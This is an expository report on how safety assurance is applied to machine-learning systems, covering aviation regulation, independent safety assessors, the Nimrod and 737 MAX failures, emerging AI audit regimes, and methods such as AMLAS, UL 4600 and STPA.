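EASA started from general rules instead of individual products. It sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that work with people as a team (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). Its 2024 guidance covered only the first two.

EASA's first proposed regulations on AI, published in November 2025, kept to the same two levels. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

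In June 2026, EASA issued a new version of its guidance that adds Level 3. It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA expects some of these applications to operate with the human user at a distance or absent.

The 2025 proposal and the 2026 guidance differ in legal force and scope. The proposal covers only systems that work alongside people, and it will bind companies once it becomes EU law. The guidance extends to systems that may work without people, but it sets out EASA's expectations for applicants and does not yet impose rules.

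EASA has also moved ahead of the committee it would normally rely on for technical detail. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of its standard, ED-324, but EUROCAE gives a date only for a preliminary gap analysis, due in June 2027. The first issue also leaves out the human factors that EASA's proposal includes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried in 2025 about whether ED-324 would arrive in time to support the rules the AI Act requires EASA to make. The committee has since missed its target.

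### Restraint or neglect

The ceiling at DAL C seems prudent, mainly because a regulator is responsible for deciding the hardest cases, which lie above it. No new system may go on an airliner without approval, and EASA has said that at first it will not accept learned components at DAL A or B. A developer who wants to use one at those levels has to persuade a regulator, and until that happens the aircraft flies without it.

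Developers might respond by arguing for DAL C when a function should have a higher grade. Neither EASA nor the FAA allows a lower grade merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. But a developer can legitimately lower the grade, for example by adding a conventional device that catches the model's dangerous errors.

Leaving out human factors is harder to defend, because the people using a system affect its safety at every grade, including those the standard covers. They can even be the reason for the grade. Collins's altitude adviser is at DAL D because a pilot decides whether to act on the network's advice. Uber relied on its operator in the same way, and she had stopped watching. A bad altitude recommendation is much less dangerous than an unseen pedestrian, and airline pilots are far better trained and supervised than Uber's operators were. But a developer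 who uses the pilot to justify a low grade ought to show that the pilot will notice when the advice is wrong, and ED-324 will not include guidance on how to show this.

Other documents partly cover human factors and security. Aviation has long had rules on cockpit design and separate standards for protecting aircraft systems from attack, but these were not written with pilots' trust in a neural network or tampering with training data in mind. EUROCAE's group plans reports on human factors and security by the end of 2026, but these will assess concerns, not set requirements. The group published its first statement of concerns in 2021, and the standard meant to address it is still a draft. EASA's proposed rules would at least make human factors part of any approval in Europe, whereas in the United States the FAA will have to raise the subject with each applicant.

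For cars, the consequences of a narrow scope depend much more on local law. In Arizona in 2018, a company whose test programme fell outside every standard could start driving without asking anyone for permission.

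## How independent assessors and auditors gain their standing

Most safety-critical industries require someone outside the design team to examine a system before it goes into service. Arizona did not require this for self-driving cars in 2018. Others accept an assessor's verdict only if they believe the assessor understands the technology and has no reason to favour the designers. Auditors of AI developers now want their verdicts to be accepted in the same way.

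### Independence under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which one or more people judge from evidence whether a system is as safe as it needs to be. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, distinguishes this from an audit, which checks only whether people followed suitable procedures. An assessor must also ask whether the safety requirements were complete, and so may catch a hazard the designers overlooked.

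The greater the danger, the more independent the assessor must be from the designers. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard, bases the required independence on the safety integrity level (SIL) for assessments of design and development, and on the severity of a possible accident for most other phases, including hazard analysis and operation.

| SIL | Typical accident | Minimum independence of the assessor |
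|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Independent person |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

An independent person can be a colleague who had no part in the work under assessment. In the two middle rows, a complex or novel design, new technology, little standardisation and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour the more independent assessor. A trained neural network has most of these features, so a SIL 3 function that used one would normally need an independent organisation to assess it.

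An independent assessor's organisation may still belong to the manufacturer. A note in the draft lets a company use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from the developers', and Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* still gives customers the same advice. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the rule for American mines, and under its definition even a "third party" can be a division or subsidiary.

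The draft allowed less independence if the company recorded its reasons, but the 2010 edition is stricter. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces that edition's SIL table, which gives minimum levels of independence. By contrast, ABB's *Functional Safety Assessments* points out that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, does not vary the required independence with the SIL or the consequences. A chemical company therefore needs to decide early which standard it will follow.

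Under the draft, assessors may question everyone involved in the work and examine all relevant information and equipment. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The plant's owner must have an assessment done before the hazards are present, but is not bound by the recommendation. If an accident followed, however, an owner who had ignored a rejection would have trouble convincing a court that the company had taken reasonable care.

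In practice the examination is fairly brief. Lundteigen says one or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on the visit and interviews. They cannot read everything, so they check samples of the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements.

### Who checks the assessors, and who pays them

One way for a buyer to judge an assessor's competence is to use the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013). Specialists from four British professional bodies wrote the framework, which covers technical skill, knowledge of the industry and behaviour. The behavioural criteria include resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when independence is under threat. But according to the framework, buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they hire an assessor, so they may leave out the qualities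 that protect independence. Under the framework, buyers should also be able to evaluate the assessor's claims themselves or hire an adviser who can.

The CASS scheme, which began with UK government funding soon after IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, is meant to make assessments more consistent. Developers can use its free checklists to prepare for an assessment or to challenge one. The CASS Scheme Association's *Registered FS Assessor scheme manual* (2023) sets out a separate scheme for registering individual assessors.

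Companies that issue certificates can seek accreditation from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which checks their competence and impartiality. The accreditation covers a stated scope. For example, DAkkS's *Annex to the Partial Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-11190-01-02* (2024) lists IEC 61508 among the standards to which one German body may certify. Some buyers have traditionally also checked certifiers themselves. NRC's *Comparison of an ISO 17065 Accreditation to a Commercial Grade Dedication* considers whether accreditation could replace a nuclear buyer's own survey of the certifier.

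IEC 61508 itself does not require a certificate. The 61508 Association's *CASS Accredited Certification* adds that no certification scheme is accepted worldwide, that quality varies, and that buyers should have competent staff check certificates carefully. A buyer without such staff has to take the certificate on trust, as the certainty trough would predict.

The company under assessment usually pays the assessor. exida's *Certification* says that the firm gets its funding from fees for its services. exida also trains engineers and gives awards to products it has certified. Yokogawa, which makes safety systems, offers independent assessments of plants that use any brand of system, which would include its own.

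None of this shows that assessors are lenient. A certifier known for worthless certificates would lose customers, and accreditation rules restrict the advice a certifier can give a company it is assessing. But an assessor who often recommends rejection may find it harder to win the next contract.

### Aviation's delegated engineers

US law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified private individuals, and for decades the agency has relied on engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers to do some of them. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of the company act for the FAA.

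For a new aircraft, Boeing writes certification plans that list the rules each part must meet and the evidence the company will provide. The FAA chooses what it will review itself. For the rest, members of a Boeing unit examine their colleagues' evidence and, if satisfied, formally find on the FAA's behalf that the design complies. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen staff.

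Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft in more detail than any regulator could, and the FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to replace them. But their independence depends on the company's willingness to let them delay its schedule. The FAA used to choose its representatives individually, but under the ODA, Boeing chose them.

### The Nimrod safety case

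Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had an adviser from a separate company. On 2 September 2006, one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the causes and the way safety cases were produced. He published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

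The Review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not told the ministry how much work remained. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's conclusion that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but a hazard analysis is supposed to find dangers such as fuel pipes close to a source of ignition.

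QinetiQ did not correct these failures. Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off BAE's work without reading the reports or checking the work properly, as The Independent reported. QinetiQ was a separate company with relevant expertise, and its client was the ministry rather than BAE. This gave it much of the formal independence that IEC 61508 requires for the most dangerous systems, but it failed because it did not examine the evidence.

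Haddon-Cave also described a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who expect to find no problems have little reason to read a long report closely. Service experience can justify confidence in a design, as Downer argues, but in this case it discouraged people from looking for a flaw that had been there for years.

Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). The ministry created an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer and made named "duty holders" responsible for safety. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents that people would read. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes his proposal for "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", so that the organisation running the aircraft would do more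 of the thinking itself.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor led the MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have let the software depend on a single sensor if it had expected pilots to lose control.

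The NTSB examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests included the software's movement of the tail surface that controls pitch, but left out the other effects of a failed sensor. The pilots in the accidents faced a shaking control column and conflicting instrument readings at the same time. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure affect the crew.

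Other inquiries looked at how the assumption got through the FAA's review. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

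The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had evidence against its own assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

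Delegation was only part of the cause. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond quickly, so a reviewer employed by the agency might also have accepted the "major" rating. But that reviewer would have been more likely to question it after seeing the 2012 result. The Nimrod's independent adviser had not read the evidence, whereas people at Boeing acting on the FAA's behalf had seen important evidence and did not pass it on.

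Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each high-angle event. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve individual members of manufacturers' units and prohibits interference with those members. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.

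These changes addressed both the assumption and the pressure, but their effect is uncertain. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had restructured its unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained.

### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

AI assurance has a market but no established profession. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the UK's technology department (DSIT) published in September 2025, counted 524 companies in the British market, employing about 12,500 people. Independent assurance firms made up a fairly small part of that market.

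DSIT identified four obstacles. Customers could not judge the quality of the services, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued the existing certificates in AI assurance. Firms struggled to find staff who understood machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. Developers were often reluctant to give assessors the information they needed, and there was little joint research into better methods.

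It then weighed three ways to improve quality:

| Option | What someone would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | The necessary training barely exists |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | A certificate could imply agreement on methods that experts still dispute |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | There are few standards to check firms against |

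DSIT chose the first as the most promising in the near term, but considered it too early to set up a regulated professional body. It promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to develop the foundations, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products, so a qualified auditor could work in this market even if nobody had decided how safe a product must be.

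The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, made seven recommendations on professionalising AI assurance. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) advised the government not to wait for a scandal before acting. It also warned against setting accreditation requirements so high that they shut out start-ups with better techniques.

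Several professions could claim AI assurance work. BCS, the British computing institute, had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and its *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* supports giving professional bodies a role in writing the code. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explained the options to accountants, who have long audited companies. DSIT took cybersecurity as its example of how to build a profession. Its list of existing training that might be useful to AI auditors included data science, cybersecurity, internal audit and software engineering, but not safety engineering.

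That omission matters more for an auditor examining software that controls a machine than for one checking a recruitment tool for bias. An accountant may know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, and a security specialist may know how to attack a model, but neither necessarily knows how to search for hazards in a chemical plant.

DSIT planned to open the fund's first round in spring 2026, and BCS expected the consortium to lay the foundations of the profession in its first year. The government that issued the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor must decide how much of it to continue. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission judged unsuitable for part of the AI Act. The certificate covers a company's management system and does not establish that any particular model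 is safe.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, has approved a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

### Auditors in the United States and Europe

American AI developers are about to hire auditors before the government has settled the standards for the controls those auditors may have to examine. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The commitment implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with the White House in September.

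The phrase "internal controls" comes from financial auditing, so its use may favour accounting firms. These firms could check whether a company has a safety team, keeps proper records and enforces its own rules. They would need help from security specialists to judge whether an attacker could steal a model, and from model evaluators to test what the model can do.

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The United States has no licensed profession of AI auditors, so the same kinds of firm will probably compete for this work. Developers and auditors have more than a year to prepare, and auditors still have to agree on what a satisfactory audit looks like.

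The EU relies more on its existing system of notified bodies, organisations that national authorities approve to assess products under EU law. Under the AI Act, these bodies must have staff who understand the relevant AI systems and data, and they may not advise the companies they assess. Since developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval.

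Safety engineers have a strong claim to part of AI assurance. exida, for example, is already a notified body for machinery. From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Assessors who have spent years checking emergency stops may then have to assess a neural network that decides when to stop a robot.

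Independent assessors are still working out how to assess AI systems. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025), O'Brien, a computer-vision specialist who assesses systems for exida, lists seven traditional techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models. O'Brien also says the industry has not agreed how to meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800.

O'Brien recommends a method for predicting how a model will perform in a new place. Testers measure its failure rate in each kind of situation, multiply that rate by how often the situation will occur, and add the results. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If 20% of encounters happen at night, it will miss 0.28% of pedestrians overall, but if half do, it will miss 0.55%. The calculation requires test data and knowledge of where people will use the system. It cannot reveal failures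 in situations that the testers left out.

The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Notified bodies do not approve these models. Under the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the most capable models also agree to use qualified outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. In this part of the EU system, expertise in testing models matters more than experience in certifying products.

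### Access, independence and the power to refuse

The new auditors' position varies widely. The table compares the clearest cases with the older arrangements.

| Assessor | Who selects and pays | Access | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional-safety assessor | Usually the plant's owner or the manufacturer | All relevant people, information and equipment | Can recommend rejection |
| Member of Boeing's ODA unit | Boeing, with FAA approval of each member | Company design data | Can withhold a finding that the aircraft needs |
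| British AI assurance firm | Its client | Whatever the client agrees to share | Can withhold its endorsement |
| EU notified body for high-risk AI | The developer chooses and pays | Documents and data, and the trained model if necessary | Can refuse a certificate that the product needs |

Assessed companies pay their assessors under both old and new arrangements, so payment alone cannot disqualify AI auditors. The arrangements differ more in access and the power to refuse. A British assurance firm may receive anything from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings. DSIT describes pilots of secure computing environments that could let outsiders run tests without taking the developer's secrets with them. These environments would remove one good reason for refusing access, but a developer could still refuse for commercial reasons unless a contract or law required it to cooperate.

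An EU notified body has the strongest position among AI assessors, though only within its limited territory. If it refuses a required certificate, the developer cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU. It must also inform other notified bodies of certain refusals, which makes it harder for the developer to find a more lenient assessor.

American auditors under the White House accord will depend on voluntary cooperation, and their clients can choose them. The audits in Illinois will have a legal basis, but they are annual, and developers release new models several times a year. A model could therefore be in use for months before an auditor examines the safeguards around it. A functional-safety assessor, by contrast, has to give a verdict before the plant starts up.

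## How university centres turn research into accepted methods

A few university centres have supplied much of the methodology available to assessors for judging trained networks. Their methods gain authority when engineers learn them, when committees or public bodies include them in their documents, and when assessors come to expect them. The people who write a method also tend to teach it, advise companies on it and sit on the committees that consider it.

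### How AMLAS works

The University of York's method for assuring learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It grew out of earlier papers, including a set of template arguments from 2020. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) turned this research into instructions for engineers. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), appeared four years later, after the English health service had written its own guidance on using the method.

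Engineers begin AMLAS after analysing the hazards of the whole system, then work through six stages as they develop the model. In each stage they collect evidence and fill in a template argument, and the completed templates form a safety case for the learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera.

| Stage | What the developers produce | Stop-sign example |
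|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, derived from those for the whole vehicle | Detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model, including the conditions it must cope with | A "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, whatever the rain, fog or glare |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a record of how the developers made and checked them | Remove German signs that British roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
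| 4. Learning | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Choose between models that miss more signs and models that report more false ones |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development | Find how much fog it takes to push the detector below its target |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration test results and arrangements for monitoring | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit the car's computer |

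Each sign appears in many frames, so the car can miss it in some of them and still detect it. This works only if the misses are scattered, but fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

The hardest step is in stage 2, where developers have to show that a detector with a mean average precision of 0.90 also meets the separate limits from stage 1 on missed signs, false detections and errors of position. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates each sign, so two detectors with the same score can miss different numbers of signs. Paterson and colleagues also list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations of conditions, and developers need images of every one that could really occur.

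The York researchers offer no general rule for deciding what score is high enough. Their open questions include how to choose precise safety metrics, how to justify the data criteria, and how to check that the evidence stays valid in service. Developers who follow AMLAS write down their reasons at every step, so an assessor can challenge them, but the assessor still needs to know enough about machine learning to judge those reasons.

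The safety case also assumes that the earlier hazard analysis produced the right requirements. As with ISO/PAS 8800, a team can complete every stage without looking for hazards that someone else missed.

AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn from rewards. The paper's test case is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, lingering in unsafe zones or hitting obstacles.

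### Who has used AMLAS

The clearest official uptake of AMLAS is in English healthcare. It began with Shakir Laher, who took a master's degree at York, where he worked with Ibrahim Habli, one of the method's creators. Laher became a safety engineer at NHS Digital, the health service's technology body at the time, and led a review of AMLAS with Habli and staff from two manufacturers. One had built a model to act as a second reader of mammograms, and the other had built one that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care.

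Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. Both companies already tested their models on data they had kept out of training. Neither explicitly traced its performance targets to hazards in the wider care of patients, and both tended to treat a good score as evidence of safety. The reviewers warned that different types of patient may need different measures. One manufacturer said that machine-learning engineers want to deploy models and might see safety work as a distraction from their real job.

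The reviewers concluded that AMLAS was clearly useful but needed a healthcare supplement, which NHS Digital then wrote. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, explains to manufacturers where to involve clinicians, how to look for bias and how to plan for changes in the patient population. It also says that they should agree with the hospital on who will monitor the model. According to the University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems*, Laher later said that NHS Digital might have arrived at a similar process alone but never had the resources to do so as quickly.

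The review identified a gap in both companies' practice, but it was not an independent test of AMLAS. Three of its six authors worked for the manufacturers, Habli had helped create AMLAS, and Laher had a York affiliation as well as his NHS post. The team also asked people what they thought of AMLAS but did not measure whether using it uncovered hazards.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), a Swedish team from a research institute and several engineering firms, reported in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* what they believed was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of York. They built an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator, and published both the software and its safety case. They deliberately kept the driving conditions simple, but AMLAS still required 34 items of evidence. They found that the simulator was a poor source of negative examples, meaning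 images of things the car should not brake for. They also found that the formula for choosing the best model involved trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. Both findings could help other teams apply AMLAS, but a demonstrator in a simulator cannot show whether the method prevents accidents.

The most telling example from practice is a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After it went into use, its developers recognised that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard their original analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues say this led to a review of the hazard analysis. The case supports the monitoring in stage 6 and shows how much the method depends on the hazards people identify before stage 1.

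York claims much wider influence. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, industries across the globe have used the method. The centre's researchers also say it has supported guidance from the British defence laboratory and the work on ISO/PAS 8800. But the three examples the centre links to are research studies. They cover the Swedish brake, a system that recommends sepsis treatment and a satellite wildfire alarm. The brake and the wildfire mission were simulated.

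Most of the money behind AMLAS came from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that owns Lloyd's Register, which sells assessment services. The foundation and the university backed the original programme with about £12 million and its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, with about £10 million. Design & Reuse's *Keysight Collaborates with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes a collaboration that the centre announced in September 2026 with Keysight, an American maker of test equipment. The partners did not disclose a sum. They plan to develop ways of producing evidence for ISO/PAS 8800, including safety scores, and Keysight expects the results to inform its own validation software. Carmakers need such methods, but Keysight will also have a commercial interest in scores that its software can calculate.

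### UL 4600 and the safety case as a standard

Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took a shorter route, through a standards body. In April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, UL invited Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, to speak about driverless vehicles. UL's Deborah Prince then began discussing a standard with him. Koopman, who was also Edge Case's chief technology officer, became the standard's lead technical contributor, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* recounts. UL had a draft by March 2019 and published UL 4600 in April 2020. By comparison, aviation's committee on machine learning, formed in 2019, is still working on its first standard.

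The work went quickly partly because Koopman and UL did not try to specify which sensors a driverless car needs or how many miles it must drive in testing. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a manufacturer to present a safety case that covers essentially everything relevant to the vehicle's safety and to keep a log of hazards, but it does not prescribe a design process.

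Most of the 281 pages are prompts. Each requirement has a list of things the manufacturer might have forgotten, graded from mandatory to recommended. One prompt concerns lightning striking a moving vehicle, and another the difficulty of seeing black tyre treads on fresh asphalt. A manufacturer can skip prompts that do not matter for its vehicle. The grades resemble those in IEC 61508's technique tables, but they rank topics to consider rather than methods to use, so they do not become obsolete when engineers change technology. In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL Standards & Engagement describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add their own items.

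The lists also grow with experience. The third edition, from March 2023, added trucks and extended the safety case to the aftermath of a crash, including vehicles left in dangerous positions and the safety of emergency crews, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). Koopman and Prince presented these changes in two webinars attended by more than 150 people from Asia and the Middle East.

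To conform to UL 4600, a manufacturer audits itself and then has an independent assessor review the safety case. The assessor can be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Companies that conform receive no certificate and need not announce it. Koopman said the only people who know are "the people in the room". That may discourage companies from treating safety as a credential to win, but outsiders can't count how many companies use the standard or see what their assessors objected to.

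The best-documented user of UL 4600 is Gatik, which runs driverless trucks between warehouses and shops. UL Standards & Engagement says Gatik bases its safety case on the standard. Gatik hired the certifier TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research to review more than 700 safety elements, including whether its safety case conforms to the standard, according to FreightWaves' *Third-party validation*. TÜV SÜD has since validated Gatik's safety case evaluation, according to Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD*. Uber's head of safety was an early member of the panel that approved the first edition. In 2023 Prince said that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard and that a Japanese research institute was studying it. Engineers also combine UL 4600 with other documents, as in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*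 (2026).

### Warwick's simulation standard

The latest university-led standard addresses the main doubt about simulated testing, whether the simulator represents reality faithfully. In November 2026 ISO announced ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for deciding whether a virtual test environment for automated vehicles is good enough. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, which also paid for the underlying research.

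Assessors using the scheme examine how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how the testers use it. How testers use it is easy to neglect, but a simulator that models dry roads accurately may be excellent for testing lane-keeping and useless for testing brakes on ice.

The scheme has a good chance of wide use because of its timing. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 34506 to support their evidence, but it does not replace the UN's own requirements. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software that relies on simulation, contributed to the document and welcomed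 it.

### When the same people write, teach and assess

Transport Canada paid for research, helped lead the committee that turned it into a standard, and is part of a government that regulates vehicles. Edge Case Research helped start UL 4600 and later reviewed a company's conformity with it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which compares traditional and frontier AI safety, discloses in a footnote that a researcher at York advised on an electric-vehicle design.

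The field is small enough that some of this is unavoidable. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a week-long seminar that Koopman and three others organised in Germany in April 2024. The people who helped to record its discussions came from York and several other universities, companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Nvidia, Edge Case Research, and the NTSB. Crash investigators can tell researchers things they would not learn from one another's papers.

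The overlap does more harm when someone needs to know whether a method works. Its authors know it best, but they have a professional stake in the answer, as their former students, clients and funders often do. The Swedish team's account of AMLAS therefore deserves more weight than York's own, even though it covers only a simulated brake.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

York, City St George's and SRI disagree about how to write a safety case, but all three think engineers should write one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that writing a safety case can itself mislead engineers.

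Leveson's own approach starts from a theory of accidents. Older methods, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to the failure of particular parts. Leveson argues that many modern accidents happen although every part does what its designers intended, because nobody adequately controlled how the parts interact. Her method for finding such problems is called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations as well as software. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous:

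- not to give it;
- to give it at all in some circumstances;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why each dangerous case might arise.

For Uber's test car, asking about a late brake command leads to the one-second delay that Uber had built in. The diagram would also include the operator, the managers and the state of Arizona, which would bring in causes that none of the four ISO documents covered. An analyst could have asked the same questions before the crash, although hindsight makes the exercise look easy.

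Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people look for evidence that confirms what they set out to show, and tend to read ambiguous evidence the same way. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will therefore find support for that conclusion. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case, which assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", fits this account well.

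The two methods do different jobs, which resolves part of the disagreement. Engineers can use STPA to find hazards and a safety case to argue that they have dealt with them. A team could, for example, use STPA to derive the requirements that AMLAS starts from. In practice, though, schools tend to recommend the methods they know. NHS Digital's guidance lists six techniques for finding hazards before AMLAS begins, including SHARD, which comes from a York doctoral thesis. The list omits STPA, although the guidance cites an earlier book by Leveson and says that the list is not exhaustive.

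Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Assurance 2.0 for AI and call it a more rigorous and critical interpretation of the safety case. They ask engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, while writing the argument and to record them in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that a car's stop-sign detector works in fog and offers test results as evidence. A reviewer might object that the fog in the test images was synthetic. The developer then has to test the detector in real fog, keep the car off foggy roads or explain why the doubt does not matter. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be so well tested that no credible new information would overturn the decision.

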